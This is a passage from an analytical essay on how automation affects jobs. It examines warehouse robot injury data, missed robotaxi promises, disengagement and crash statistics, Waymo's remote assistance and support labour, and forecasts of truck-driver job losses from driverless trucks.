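The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of trade unions, found higher overall injury rates at Amazon's robotic warehouses, using data for 2017 to 2020 that the company had submitted to the government. In the coalition's online survey of nearly 1,000 Amazon workers, respondents said that robots had increased the pace of work. A union survey of volunteers probably attracts people with complaints, but the injury data come from Amazon.

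These results are compatible with the ILR Review study. If severe injuries fall by 40 per cent and minor ones rise by 77 per cent, the total rises unless about two thirds or more of the original injuries were severe. American warehousing as a whole recorded 4.8 cases per 100 full-time workers in 2024, of which 1.5 involved days off work. If those 1.5 are the severe ones, the same changes would raise the total by about 40 per cent. Amazon's claim that robots prevent serious injuries and the unions' claim that more people get hurt can therefore both be true.

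When warehouse workers pick faster, it is harder for a robot to match them. But the injuries and exhaustion that come with a faster pace also make workers more expensive to keep, which makes the robot a better investment.

### Moving into monitoring and repair

Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, California, has hundreds of robots that carry goods, sort packages and move carts. It employs more than 3,000 people, up from about 1,000 when it opened in 2023, according to Stenlund's account of Business Insider's 2026 visit. Amazon attributes the growth to demand. A new warehouse usually takes time to fill up, so its first year is a poor baseline. Amazon also did not say how many more packages the site now handles, so it is unclear whether workers now spend more or less time on each package.

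Mohammed Khan, who manages the site, said that one Robin, the arm that moves finished packages, does the work of two to seven people who used to sort by hand. That is a very wide range for a jobs forecast, since ten arms could replace 20 people or 70. Khan said the sorters had moved to other tasks. Workers now watch the robots, clear stoppages and check that the machines handle goods correctly, and some have trained in maintenance and robotics.

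People also deal with damaged products, wrong labels and misplaced items. They load the trucks, fitting packages together to waste little space, though Amazon is looking for ways to automate this.

Amazon says its newer warehouses have about 30 per cent more skilled jobs in fields such as engineering and maintenance. How many jobs that adds depends on how many there were before. If a warehouse with 1,000 workers had 50 such jobs, it would gain 15. If robots also reduced the labour it needed by a fifth, 200 posts would go, and the 15 new jobs could employ fewer than one in ten of the people who had held them. Growing sales would have to keep the rest employed, as seems to have happened at Tracy. When a reporter asked Khan whether robots would eventually replace warehouse jobs, including his own, he said he could not predict it, according to IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026).

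## Robotaxis: missed dates and the human work that remains

Most people who misjudged warehouse robots expected them too early, but some well-informed people first made the opposite mistake about driverless cars. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who had worked with Autor on routine and non-routine tasks, used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something computers could hardly do. A driver making that turn has to judge the speed of approaching cars, watch for pedestrians and guess what other people intend. Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering a set of rules that would reproduce the driver's behavior. The MIT News headline *Computers won't replace human capacity for problem-solving in workplace, authors write* reflects their general view.

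Six years later, Google announced that its cars had driven themselves about 140,000 miles on Californian roads, with a person ready to take over. Machine learning lets software learn much of the driving behaviour from examples, whereas Levy and Murnane had assumed that a programmer had to write down the rules.

### Promises with dates

From about 2015, company leaders erred in the other direction. Many of their promises concerned robotaxis, which are taxis without a driver that passengers order through an app. These are some of the best known:

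| Promise | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk of Tesla, December 2015: complete autonomy in about two years | 2017 | Tesla opened a small taxi service in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat |
| Ford, August 2016: a car with no steering wheel, working in a ride-hailing service | 2021 | Argo AI, the self-driving company Ford backed, closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, September 2016: most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | 2021 | Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021 |
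| General Motors, November 2017: robotaxis in large cities | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022, and General Motors disbanded it in 2024 |
| Musk, April 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Tesla had none in 2020 |
| Musk, October 2025: 500 cars in Austin | 2025 | A month later he spoke of doubling the fleet, to about 60 |
| Waymo, owned by Google's parent company: service in Austin and Atlanta | 2025 | Waymo opened in both cities |

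Waymo kept its promise, which covered two named cities and was due within months. Most of the other promises were to deliver, by a set date, an ability that nobody had yet demonstrated.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to score them every year until 2050. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) also scores a chart of 20 predictions that executives had made by about 2017. By his count, none of the 18 that were due by the end of 2025 has come true, on time or late.

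His own predictions mostly take the form "no earlier than". He wrote that no American city would have a driverless taxi service with fixed pick-up points before 2021, that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest cities before 2028, and that no service would pick people up and drop them anywhere, as Uber does, before 2032. But at the start of 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like the Uber-style service he had ruled out until 2032.

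Brooks has not marked that prediction as a plain failure, because remote workers still help the cars. This is a reasonable way to judge whether engineers have delivered what they promised, but it is the wrong standard for a jobs forecast. A taxi driver loses the fare even if a remote worker helps the car around a parked lorry, so the effect on jobs depends on how much human time each trip still takes.

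Permits would have been a better guide to robotaxi launches than executives' promises. Goytia (2026), in *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*, reported that Tesla again logged no autonomous test miles on California's public roads in 2025, although Musk kept saying that a driverless service there was months away. Under rules the state adopted in April 2026, a company must drive 50,000 miles with a test driver before it can get a permit to test an ordinary car without one, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). It was therefore clear that Tesla was not about to launch there. But permits give forecasters little advance notice of a launch, and a company that holds one may never open a service.

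### Miles between takeovers

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report every disengagement, meaning each time the software switched off or the test driver took over because of a fault or a safety concern. Miles driven per disengagement should rise as the software improves, so it was an obvious measure for forecasters to project.

For several years, Waymo's test cars drove farther each year between disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the software. Waymo (2019) reported 11,017 miles per disengagement for 2018, half the previous year's rate of takeovers. Claims Journal (2020) reported 13,219 miles for 2019, and Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, reported 29,945 for 2020, Waymo's sixth annual improvement in a row.

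| Year | Waymo | Another leading company |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 11,017 | |
| 2019 | 13,219 | Cruise, 12,221 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | Cruise, 28,520 |
| 2021 | about 7,900 | AutoX, 50,100 |
| 2022 | about 17,000 | Cruise, about 96,000 |
| 2025 | 19,234 | Zoox, 60,682 |

A forecaster at the end of 2020 might have assumed that cars would be ready to drive alone once disengagements were as rare as injury crashes among human drivers. Waymo's published benchmark for human drivers is 3.90 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 256,000 miles. Waymo's miles per disengagement had grown by 65 per cent a year since 2018, and at that rate would have reached 256,000 in early 2025.

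Waymo had already opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and it began driverless operation in San Francisco in 2022. Its disengagement figure had become almost four times worse just before the San Francisco start. In 2025, when she expected the threshold to be reached, Waymo reported 19,234 miles per disengagement, less than a tenth of the threshold. But by September it was making over a million passenger trips a month in California.

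Company rankings by miles per disengagement were no better as a guide. AutoX came top in 2021, but Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *California DMV stats reveal autonomous driving safety efforts* quotes an analyst who noted that it had driven only 50,100 miles, with a single disengagement. A second would have halved its score. Cruise led in 2022, with nine disengagements in over 863,000 miles, and lost its permit the next year. Amazon's Zoox scored three times as well as Waymo in 2025, according to state data compiled by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, yet Brooks puts Zoox about two years behind Waymo.

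Much of the trouble is that companies decided where to test. City streets full of pedestrians are much harder than motorways, as Robohub's *California publishes robocar intervention reports* pointed out, and many teams did most of their testing in other states. A company could improve its score by choosing easier roads. Sensible preparations for expansion, such as introducing a new vehicle or testing more in a city, could also make its score worse. The journalist Hawkins reported in The Verge that Waymo blamed its decline in 2021 on introducing a new vehicle, and Waymo was also testing more in San Francisco that year.

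Companies also set their own rules for intervening. They typically told test drivers to take over if they had any doubt, but how readily drivers doubted the software varied by person and employer. A cautious company would report more disengagements than a reckless one with the same software. Some companies described the cause of each takeover in detail, while others gave almost no explanation.

The biggest flaw in the disengagement data appeared once services opened. Companies don't have to report disengagements on trips they make under a deployment permit, the permit for a commercial service, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). When a car becomes good enough to carry paying passengers on a street, those miles can therefore drop out of the data. The remaining miles come from testing, often of new vehicles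 or software or in new places. Waymo's score could therefore stay flat for years while its service improved.

California abolished the reports in April 2026. The California DMV wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", since companies had to include precautionary and routine takeovers. Companies now report total miles, hard braking in tests, system failures during which a test driver takes over, and immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane until someone retrieves it or drives it away. They must give the length of each immobilisation in minutes. Immobilisation reports are more useful to a jobs forecaster than the old measure because they record occasions when a car needed human labour, but they omit routine requests for remote help.

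### Counting crashes instead

Waymo reports that its driverless cars have 0.02 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.22 for human drivers in the same cities. For crashes with any reported injury, the figures are 0.71 and 3.90.

Companies can't choose whether to have a crash in the way they choose when to take over from the software. But serious crashes are so rare that it takes a very long time to measure them. If crashes happen independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of driving $M$ miles without one is

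$$e^{-\lambda M}$$

This falls to 5 per cent when $M$ is about $3/\lambda$. A robotaxi company that has had no crashes can therefore be fairly confident that its cars are safer than human drivers only after they have covered three times the average distance between human drivers' crashes. That distance is about 800,000 miles for crashes with any injury and about 14 million for those with serious injuries. Americans drive a little over three trillion miles a year and about 40,000 people die in crashes, or one for every 80 million miles, so a company would need about 240 million miles without a death. The required distance increases if the company has even one such crash.

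Waymo drove only 70,000 miles without a driver in San Francisco in 2022, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Human drivers would average about 0.5 injury crashes over that distance, at Waymo's benchmark for the city, so its crash record there could not have shown whether the cars were ready. By 2024 Waymo was driving 13.5 million driverless miles a year in San Francisco, and by early 2026 more than four million a week across all its cities, so the evidence became strong only after the service had grown.

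Robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact, including a scrape against a parking-gate arm, whereas people fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police. This difference distorts all comparisons of their crash rates. To correct for it, Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, read accounts of 977 incidents between 2021 and 2024 and removed those that didn't qualify. They judged that a reasonable person would have called the police, or might have, about only 22 per cent of the remaining 736. Counting all 736 would have made self-driving cars look more than four times as prone to crashes as they were.

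On this basis, driverless Waymos had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than people driving in the same areas, and ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often. The judgements are subjective, and the mileage comes from Waymo, the only operator that publishes enough mileage data. The study covers a period before the driverless cars used motorways. Still, it was done outside the company and, like Waymo's own figures, also found fewer crashes.

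One bad crash can shut down a robotaxi company even if its average record is good. In August 2023 California allowed Cruise to run a paid service around the clock. On 2 October a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. The state withdrew Cruise's permit amid claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging. A forecaster could not have predicted from any trend in the driving data that Cruise, which led the 2022 disengagement table, would be out of business two years later.

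### The service in 2026

In February 2026 Waymo had about 3,000 vehicles in six American cities and was providing more than 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Brooks quotes an estimate of about 1,800 vehicles for the previous August. In California, people requested 3.9 million trips in the last quarter of 2025, 40 per cent more than in the quarter before, and Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* shows that Waymo fulfilled 95.5 per cent of them.

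No other American operator was close. At the start of the year, Zoox was giving free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. In June, 36 companies held California permits to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58. Six had received permits to test without a driver. In China, Baidu reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides for the third quarter of 2025, or about 240,000 a week. Pony.ai, which twice lost a permit in California, moved its operations to China.

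The rides differ somewhat from taxi rides. Brooks took two dozen Waymo trips in San Francisco in 2025 and usually waited longer than he would have for an Uber. The car set the pickup spot and rarely dropped him at his door. Waymo also picks the cities and streets it serves, much as Amazon picks the items it gives its robots.

### Remote assistance

When a Waymo car encounters something ambiguous, such as a blocked lane, it can send a question to a remote assistant, who answers or suggests a path around the obstacle. The car keeps driving itself throughout and can reject the advice. This remote assistance differs from remote driving, in which a person steers the car. Tesla's staff can also drive cars remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour.

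In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how many people do this work and how often cars need them. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, records that all seven refused to give the frequency. Aurora, a driverless-truck company, replied that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo, in its letter to Markey, called the figure a trade secret, but said that requests per mile had fallen and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers.

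Waymo disclosed that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, or one for every 43 vehicles in the fleet. Together they work about 11,760 hours a week. Spread over 400,000 rides a week, that is about 1.8 minutes per ride, including the time assistants spend waiting for a request.

These numbers are consistent with fairly frequent requests. Brooks writes that people believe robotaxis need help every few miles. If Waymo's cars received help every five miles, assistants would handle 800,000 requests a week and could spend 53 seconds on each. Waymo says a typical exchange lasts only seconds. A car could therefore depend on people all day and still need very little of their time, so we could not tell from the frequency of requests alone how many jobs are at stake.

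Motional, another robotaxi developer, told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles caused about 90 per cent of its remote sessions in 2022 and about 6 per cent in 2026. This shows that its cars got better at passing obstacles, but nobody can tell whether the total number of sessions fell without knowing how many there were in each year.

About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines, so a forecast of American jobs should leave out about half of this remaining work. The assistants in the United States include all the senior staff who deal with crashes, police and towing. Remote help can also introduce mistakes. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information.

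Waymo needs enough staff to handle surges in its cars' requests for help, as well as the average load. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo suspended the service.

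The checks added up to little work, but they arrived together. Even if every dark signal had led to a 30-second check, the total would have been 58 hours, or less than an hour each for 70 people. One power cut can make hundreds of cars request checks at once, whereas a warehouse robot that drops a book doesn't cause other robots to drop theirs. Waymo's solution was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they would request fewer checks, which also means it doesn't have to keep spare staff for rare events.

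### Cleaning, charging and rescue

Remote assistants are only a small part of Waymo's support staff, according to its letter. The company also lists mechanics, cleaners and other service staff, electricians who maintain the chargers, security guards, depot managers, and professional drivers who test the technology. It gives rough totals, "thousands of jobs" in the United States and "hundreds of job opportunities" in the cities it serves, but no figure for any one kind of work.

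Some of the work is casual. Brooks describes an app called Honk, through which Waymo pays people around $20 to sort out a stuck car. They might close a door that a passenger left open, which a human taxi driver would otherwise do. Tow-truck operators also use the app.

If a ride-hailing driver completes two trips an hour, 400,000 rides a week take 200,000 hours of driving and waiting, equal to 5,000 full-time drivers. If each of Waymo's 3,000 cars needs an hour of cleaning, charging and repair a day, that adds 21,000 hours a week to the 11,760 of remote assistance. The total is about 16 per cent of the drivers' hours, or just under five minutes a ride. Cleaning, charging and repair would have to take about nine hours per car each day before robotaxis stopped saving labour.

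Both assumptions are rough, and the estimate leaves out test drivers and engineers. It is also slightly biased against robotaxis, because human drivers clean and refuel their own cars, often unpaid. But robotaxis would still save a lot of labour if either number changed substantially.

Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether robotaxis make money, but on these figures that now seems less likely for Waymo. If better software let one assistant cover 86 cars instead of 43, each ride would take 0.9 minutes less human time. Cutting depot work from an hour per car to half an hour would save 1.6 minutes per ride. How well the cars drive may no longer limit the labour saving very much, at least in cities where the service already runs, so it may be less useful for forecasters to track.

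### What happens to taxi and ride-hailing drivers

The 5,000 full-time drivers in this calculation are closer to an upper limit than an estimate of displacement, because some passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home. If a third of the rides would not have gone to human drivers, the rest amount to about 3,300 drivers' work. If the market is growing quickly enough, human drivers may keep all their existing trips and miss out only on the growth.

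Any loss will also be hard to see in the usual statistics. Uber and Lyft drivers in the United States are mostly self-employed, so they don't appear in the monthly payroll count that was useful for warehouses. A driver who gets fewer requests isn't laid off, but waits longer between trips, earns less per hour, and may drive less or find other work. The number of active accounts might hardly change. Displacement, in the sense of fewer paid hours, would show up as a fall in the share of logged-in time that drivers spend with a passenger.

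A convincing study would need trip records from before and after a launch, and similar cities without robotaxis for comparison. San Francisco alone is a poor test, because tourism, office attendance and fares there changed for other reasons over the same years. Falling pay would not be enough evidence either, because taxi drivers' pay can fall when more people are able to do the job, as in Thompson's example of satellite navigation.

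Austin and Atlanta offer a cleaner comparison because riders there can book Waymo's cars through the Uber app. Uber can see which requests went to a robotaxi, which passengers declined one and waited for a human driver, and how nearby drivers' earnings changed. But the fleets were small in August 2025, at an estimated 100 cars in Austin and 36 in Atlanta. At Waymo's later average of 133 rides per car per week, they would do the work of roughly 170 and 60 full-time drivers, which would be hard to detect among all the people driving for Uber in a large city. San Francisco's 800 cars would do the work of about 1,300 drivers, so an effect on earnings should be visible there first, although that city is also where the effect is hardest to separate from other influences.

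## Long-haul trucks: forecasts of lost jobs and what drivers do besides driving

The biggest forecasts of jobs lost to driverless vehicles were about trucks rather than taxis. In December 2016, President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers estimated in the White House report *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* that driverless vehicles could threaten or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million American jobs. More than half of those jobs belonged to heavy-truck drivers.

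### How the forecasts reached millions

The Council listed occupations that consist mostly of driving and estimated what share of the jobs in each was at risk.

| Occupation | Jobs, May 2015 | Share at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers | 1,678,280 | 80–100% |
| Light truck and delivery drivers | 826,510 | 20–60% |
| School bus drivers | 505,560 | 30–40% |
| Self-employed ride-hailing drivers | 364,000 | 90–100% |
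| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 180,960 | 60–100% |
| City and intercity bus drivers | 168,620 | 60–100% |

The shares allow for work other than driving. School bus drivers have a low share because someone has to look after the children. But the Council included nearly all heavy-truck drivers in its total, even those who never leave their own city. It warned that the total left out new jobs and that the change could take years or decades.

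Other people used even larger numbers. Gittleman and Monaco, two economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, traced the common claim of three million or more truckers to a misread statistical category. Land Line's *Research undermines panic of automation displacing trucking jobs* explains that the category also includes delivery drivers and sales workers who drive. Only 1.7 million of the 3 million people in the category drove heavy trucks in 2016.

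*Truck-Driving Jobs* (Gittleman and Monaco, 2020) calls predictions of an imminent loss of millions of jobs overstated. Companies were mainly trying to automate long trips, and about a quarter of heavy trucks make hauls of 201 miles or more. That puts about 450,000 drivers at risk, according to *Automation Isn’t About to Make Truckers Obsolete* (Gittleman and Monaco, 2019). If the Council had counted only a quarter of heavy-truck drivers, its total would have been 1.3 to 1.8 million.

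### The parts of a trucker's job

Many drivers do a lot besides drive. This is roughly how the work divides, and who would do each part if machines drove only on motorways:

| Part of the job | What it involves | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway driving | Long stretches between exits | The truck |
| Local driving | City streets, road works, loading docks | A local driver |
| Inspection | Checking brakes, tyres, lights and load | Depot staff, with sensors on the road |
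| Loading | Coupling trailers, securing cargo, sometimes lifting it | A local driver or the customer's staff |
| Paperwork | Logs, delivery documents, dealing with customers | A local driver, with software |
| Breakdowns | Warning traffic, getting repairs, guarding the load | A crew that drives out to the truck |

Sensors can detect a soft tyre or a shifted load, but a person still has to fix it. More than 80 per cent of tractor-trailer jobs require medium or heavy strength, according to Land Line, mostly because of loading. Brookings' *Automated trucking's rapid rise overlooks the need for skilled labor* adds that truck driving scores lower than most occupations for "degree of automation" in the government's O\*NET database. That is weak evidence that the jobs are safe from automation, because the score measures how automated the work already is, not how easily it could be automated.

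Duties also vary a lot between drivers. The sociologist Steve Viscelli explains in *Driverless?* (2018) that truckload drivers, who take a full trailer from one customer to another, rarely load or unload it. Long-haul drivers usually call a repair crew when something breaks, and some union contracts limit them to driving.

A driverless truck that breaks down needs someone to come out to it, and it may be robbed before help arrives. But breakdowns would have to be very frequent to cancel the saving in drivers' time. At 50 miles an hour, a driver takes 200 hours to cover 10,000 miles. If a driverless truck needed four hours of human help over that distance, this would use up 2 per cent of the time saved.

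### Machines on the motorway, people at the ends

Most developers planned to automate only the motorway driving. *Optimizing Autonomous Transfer Hub Networks* (2023) describes the usual plan. A local driver collects a trailer from the customer and takes it to a transfer hub, a yard near a motorway exit. A driverless truck pulls the trailer to another hub near its destination, and a second local driver delivers it from there.

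Truckload carriers move a typical load about 500 miles. In Viscelli's example, 450 of those miles are on the motorway and take about nine hours. If collecting and delivering the load take three hours each, including waiting, the whole trip takes 15 hours of human work, and the driverless truck removes nine of them, or 60 per cent. Staffing the hubs would add back some hours of work.

This division of work can eliminate a long-haul job even though people still do most of its tasks. Collection and delivery happen hundreds of miles apart, so if nobody rides in the truck, the same person can't do both. A firm can therefore do without a driver before it has automated all her tasks, by giving the rest to people who live near each end of the route.

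Viscelli also considered other arrangements. One driver could lead a convoy of driverless trucks and deal with breakdowns, which would keep some long-haul jobs and probably improve them. A driver could sleep in the back while the truck drove itself, although people sleep badly in moving trucks. Trucks could travel directly between warehouses near motorway exits, with no local drivers. Viscelli thought this last option would eliminate the most jobs.

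The hub plan assumes that motorways are easier for machines than city streets. Most of the experts Viscelli interviewed thought machines were decades away from driving safely on local roads, but Waymo's cars were driving more than four million miles a week by early 2026, most of them in cities. Aurora, the leading American driverless-truck company, had covered about 440,000 miles in total by June. A loaded truck at motorway speed needs much more room to stop than a taxi in town, so its sensors have to detect obstacles further ahead. If trucks gain the skills that robotaxis already have, some of the local driving in the hub plan may be automated too.

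### The same trucks counted in jobs and in hours

Viscelli estimated that driverless trucks put 294,000 jobs at risk, at a time when other forecasts suggested that nearly all of about 2.1 million heavy-truck drivers could lose theirs. He counted only long-distance work with few specialised tasks, at companies large enough to buy the technology. For most of these jobs, he divided the revenue of the large firms by their average revenue per driver:

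| Type of work | Revenue of large firms | Revenue per driver | Jobs at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loads in ordinary trailers | $30.5 billion | $174,000 | 175,000 |
| Full refrigerated loads | $7.6 billion | $209,000 | 36,000 |
| Combined loads from several customers | $33.7 billion | $266,000 | 51,000 |
| Parcels | not used | not used | 32,000 |

The division gives 127,000 drivers for combined loads, but Viscelli counted only the 40 per cent he thought drove between terminals. For parcels, he counted the tractors that UPS and FedEx probably used for long-distance work and assumed one job per tractor. If two people share a tractor on different shifts, the estimate is too low.

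The estimate of 294,000 also omits job losses at smaller companies, which matters more. Viscelli expected that some of these companies would be unable to afford driverless trucks and might go out of business. Their drivers would then lose their jobs because a competitor had automated, so the estimate is closer to the number of jobs at the firms that adopt the trucks than to the total at risk.

An analysis of the 2017 Commodity Flow Survey, a federal sample of shipments, instead estimated the hours that machines could take over as they spread to more places and seasons. It used a mapping service to split trips of more than 150 miles into motorway and city driving. Driverless trucks limited to the southern states would affect about 10 per cent of long-haul hours. Adding the rest of the country from April to September would raise the share to more than half. If the trucks could drive every motorway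 all year, the share would be 94 per cent.

The 94 per cent figure is probably too high as a share of working time, because the calculation counts drivers' compulsory ten-hour rests, mostly as motorway hours, and leaves out loading and waiting. For the 500-mile load described above, motorway driving takes only 60 per cent of the working time once waiting is included.

Still, the estimates conflict less than they seem to, because some count jobs and others give a share of hours, and the two have to be combined before they can be compared. Applying the 94 per cent share to Viscelli's 294,000 drivers gives about 276,000 jobs, and Gittleman and Monaco's 450,000 gives 423,000. If the trucks can work only in the South, the figures fall to 29,000 and 45,000. A forecaster therefore needs to know where and in what weather the trucks can work at least as much as how many truckers there are.

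### Whether trucking is a job with few tasks

Imas and Shukla classify long-haul trucking as a job with few tasks, assuming that other people do the loading and logistics. Gittleman and Monaco list many duties besides driving and conclude that truckers will remain in demand.

Each pair is right about different drivers. The 211,000 people in Viscelli's estimate who haul full loads mostly just drive, as Imas and Shukla say. But Imas and Shukla introduce their argument with roughly 3 million American truck drivers, most of whom make shorter trips or have more varied work. A driver who delivers heavy machinery and unloads it herself has a job much more like the one Gittleman and Monaco describe.

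A long list of duties also protects a driver's job less than it seems to, because a firm can give those duties to someone else. If a driver spends an hour inspecting her truck and nine hours driving it, the firm can automate the driving and pay a mechanic at the hub to inspect one truck after another. The tasks most likely to protect a driver are those that need someone on board during the trip, such as looking after live animals.

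### Whether local jobs would replace the lost ones

Some companies promised that self-driving trucks would increase the number of driving jobs. In 2018 Uber forecast about a million self-driving trucks on American roads by 2028. According to The Truth About Cars' *Autonomous Tech Won't Displace Truckers, Biased Studies Claim* (2018), Uber expected trucking jobs to grow by 766,000 over the decade without self-driving trucks, and by even more with them because cheaper freight would create local work around the hubs. Uber stopped developing self-driving trucks in 2018.

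For the 500-mile load, people would still do six of the original 15 hours of work, so freight would have to grow to two and a half times its old level to keep total hours the same. Labour makes up about 40 per cent of the cost of trucking, so if labour costs per load fell in line with hours, the price could fall by 24 per cent. Demand elasticity would have to be about 3.3 for that price cut to bring in enough freight. Trucks already carry about 70 per cent of American freight by weight, which makes such growth unlikely. Using trucks around the clock would lower prices further, but probably not by enough.

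Torc, which develops driverless trucks, also says they will not replace truckers. Torc's *Potential Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks* (2025) forecasts that the weight of freight carried by truck will rise 24 per cent, from 11.27 billion tons in 2024 to 13.99 billion in 2035. Even with that growth, the loads that go through hubs would need only half as much human time as before. Torc also cites more than 240,000 driver openings a year, but most openings replace people who leave, so openings can continue while an occupation shrinks.

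Viscelli thought new driving jobs might outnumber the lost ones, but he expected much of the growth to come from online shopping, which would add jobs even if long-haul drivers kept theirs. These jobs would also pay less. In his data, drivers who carried combined loads between terminals earned an average of about $69,000 a year, compared with about $36,000 for local pickup and delivery drivers. A forecast of only the total number of driving jobs would not show this loss of pay.

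### Driverless trucks in late 2026

Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, at first only by day and in good weather. Within weeks it put an observer back in the cab at the request of PACCAR, which makes the trucks. These trips showed what the software could do, but they didn't save much labour because an observer has to be paid even if they never touch the controls.

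In July 2026 Aurora introduced a second generation of trucks, built with the manufacturer International. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) describes cheaper hardware designed to last a million miles. *Aurora二代无人驾驶硬件移除安全员加速规模商用* (CFi.CN, 2026) reports that the new trucks can run with nobody on board, although PACCAR and Volvo had not yet approved this for their own trucks. Aurora had ten driverless routes, all in the Sun Belt, where snow is rare. These routes therefore fall largely within the scenario that affects 10 per cent of long-haul hours.

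Aurora's 440,000 miles are too few to establish how safe the trucks are. A robotaxi company needs about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show that its cars are safer than human drivers, and trucks would probably need more, because injury crashes are rarer per mile on motorways.

Other companies are behind Aurora. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reports that Kodiak planned to start driverless long-haul service by the end of 2026 and said in September that its safety case, the documented argument that its trucks are safe, was 93 per cent complete. That percentage is hard to use in a forecast because the last 7 per cent could take longer than the rest. Volvo and its partners had launched a service in Texas by October, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026).

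Federal regulations are still written for trucks with drivers. They require the driver to be satisfied that the truck is safe before setting off, and to put out warning triangles or similar devices within ten minutes of stopping at the roadside. Aurora asked to use flashing lights on the cab instead of these devices. Regulators refused in December 2024 but granted a temporary waiver in October 2025. Regulators can therefore remove one of the driver's duties by changing a rule, without a firm having to build a machine to do it.

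California issued its first permits to test driverless trucks in August 2026, to Aurora and Kodiak. The Teamsters union had sued days earlier to have the rules repealed, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026). Test permits don't allow regular commercial service.

Driverless trucking is still a tiny business. CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026) reports that Aurora lost $270 million in the second quarter on revenue of $2 million. Aurora planned to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year, bringing in about $80 million a year, or $400,000 each. At its target price of just over $2 a mile, each truck would have to drive nearly 200,000 miles a year to earn that. If a human driver covers about 100,000 miles a year, the 200 trucks would do the motorway work of about 400 people.

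Aurora plans to move customers to a subscription of at least 85 cents a mile for trucks they own. Viscelli's pay figures for drivers of full loads come to about 50 cents a mile at 100,000 miles a year, but they date from 2014 and exclude benefits. Labour costs have risen since, but the saving per mile is probably still modest. Much of the appeal must come from being able to keep the truck running when a human driver would have to sleep.

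Production is growing faster. Aurora's manufacturing partner, Roush, aimed to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). The trucking company Hirschbach has a preliminary agreement to put 500 of the trucks into service in 2027 and 2028. In *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, Paxton (2026) describes the industry in the early 2020s as a graveyard of failed start-ups but now sees "signs of life".

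If Roush built 1,000 trucks a year, Aurora's system would be running in about 2,200 trucks by the end of 2028. Uber had forecast a million for that year. Viscelli's forecast was much closer. The most aggressive timeline he considered realistic had a few fleets running between hubs in the Southwest by 2025 and several thousand driverless trucks by 2028. The industry is only a little behind that schedule, although the companies he named as pioneers have dropped out. Starsky closed in 2020, and in 2023 Embark sold itself and Waymo shelved its truck programme.

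### Truck driver employment since 2016

The number of heavy-truck drivers has risen since the White House report. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.70 million in May 2016, 1.86 million in May 2019 and 2.04 million in May 2023. These figures exclude self-employed drivers, who own many of the trucks on long routes.

The count did fall by about 60,000 between May 2019 and May 2020, when the pandemic closed factories and shops. It recovered as people stuck at home bought more goods. Freight rates dropped from 2022, and in 2023 the trucking company Yellow collapsed, ending about 30,000 jobs, many of them held by drivers. Automation caused none of these losses, because no company ran a regular driverless service on American motorways until 2025.

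In 2026 it is still easy to separate the effect of driverless trucks on jobs from other causes, but it will get harder as the fleet grows. If Aurora's 200 trucks do the work of 400 drivers, that is about 0.02 per cent of the occupation. A change of even 10,000 jobs in a year would have to come almost entirely from other causes, such as weak demand or company bankruptcies.

About 147,000 driverless trucks would be needed to do the motorway work of Viscelli's 294,000 drivers. Building them at 1,000 a year would take 147 years. If production started at 1,000 in 2027 and doubled every year, the fleet would be large enough in 2034. Roughly a tenth of drivers leave the occupation each year, so carriers could avoid layoffs until about 2031 by hiring fewer people. After that, the trucks would replace drivers faster than drivers left.

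## Postal addresses and bank cheques: two early cases of machine reading

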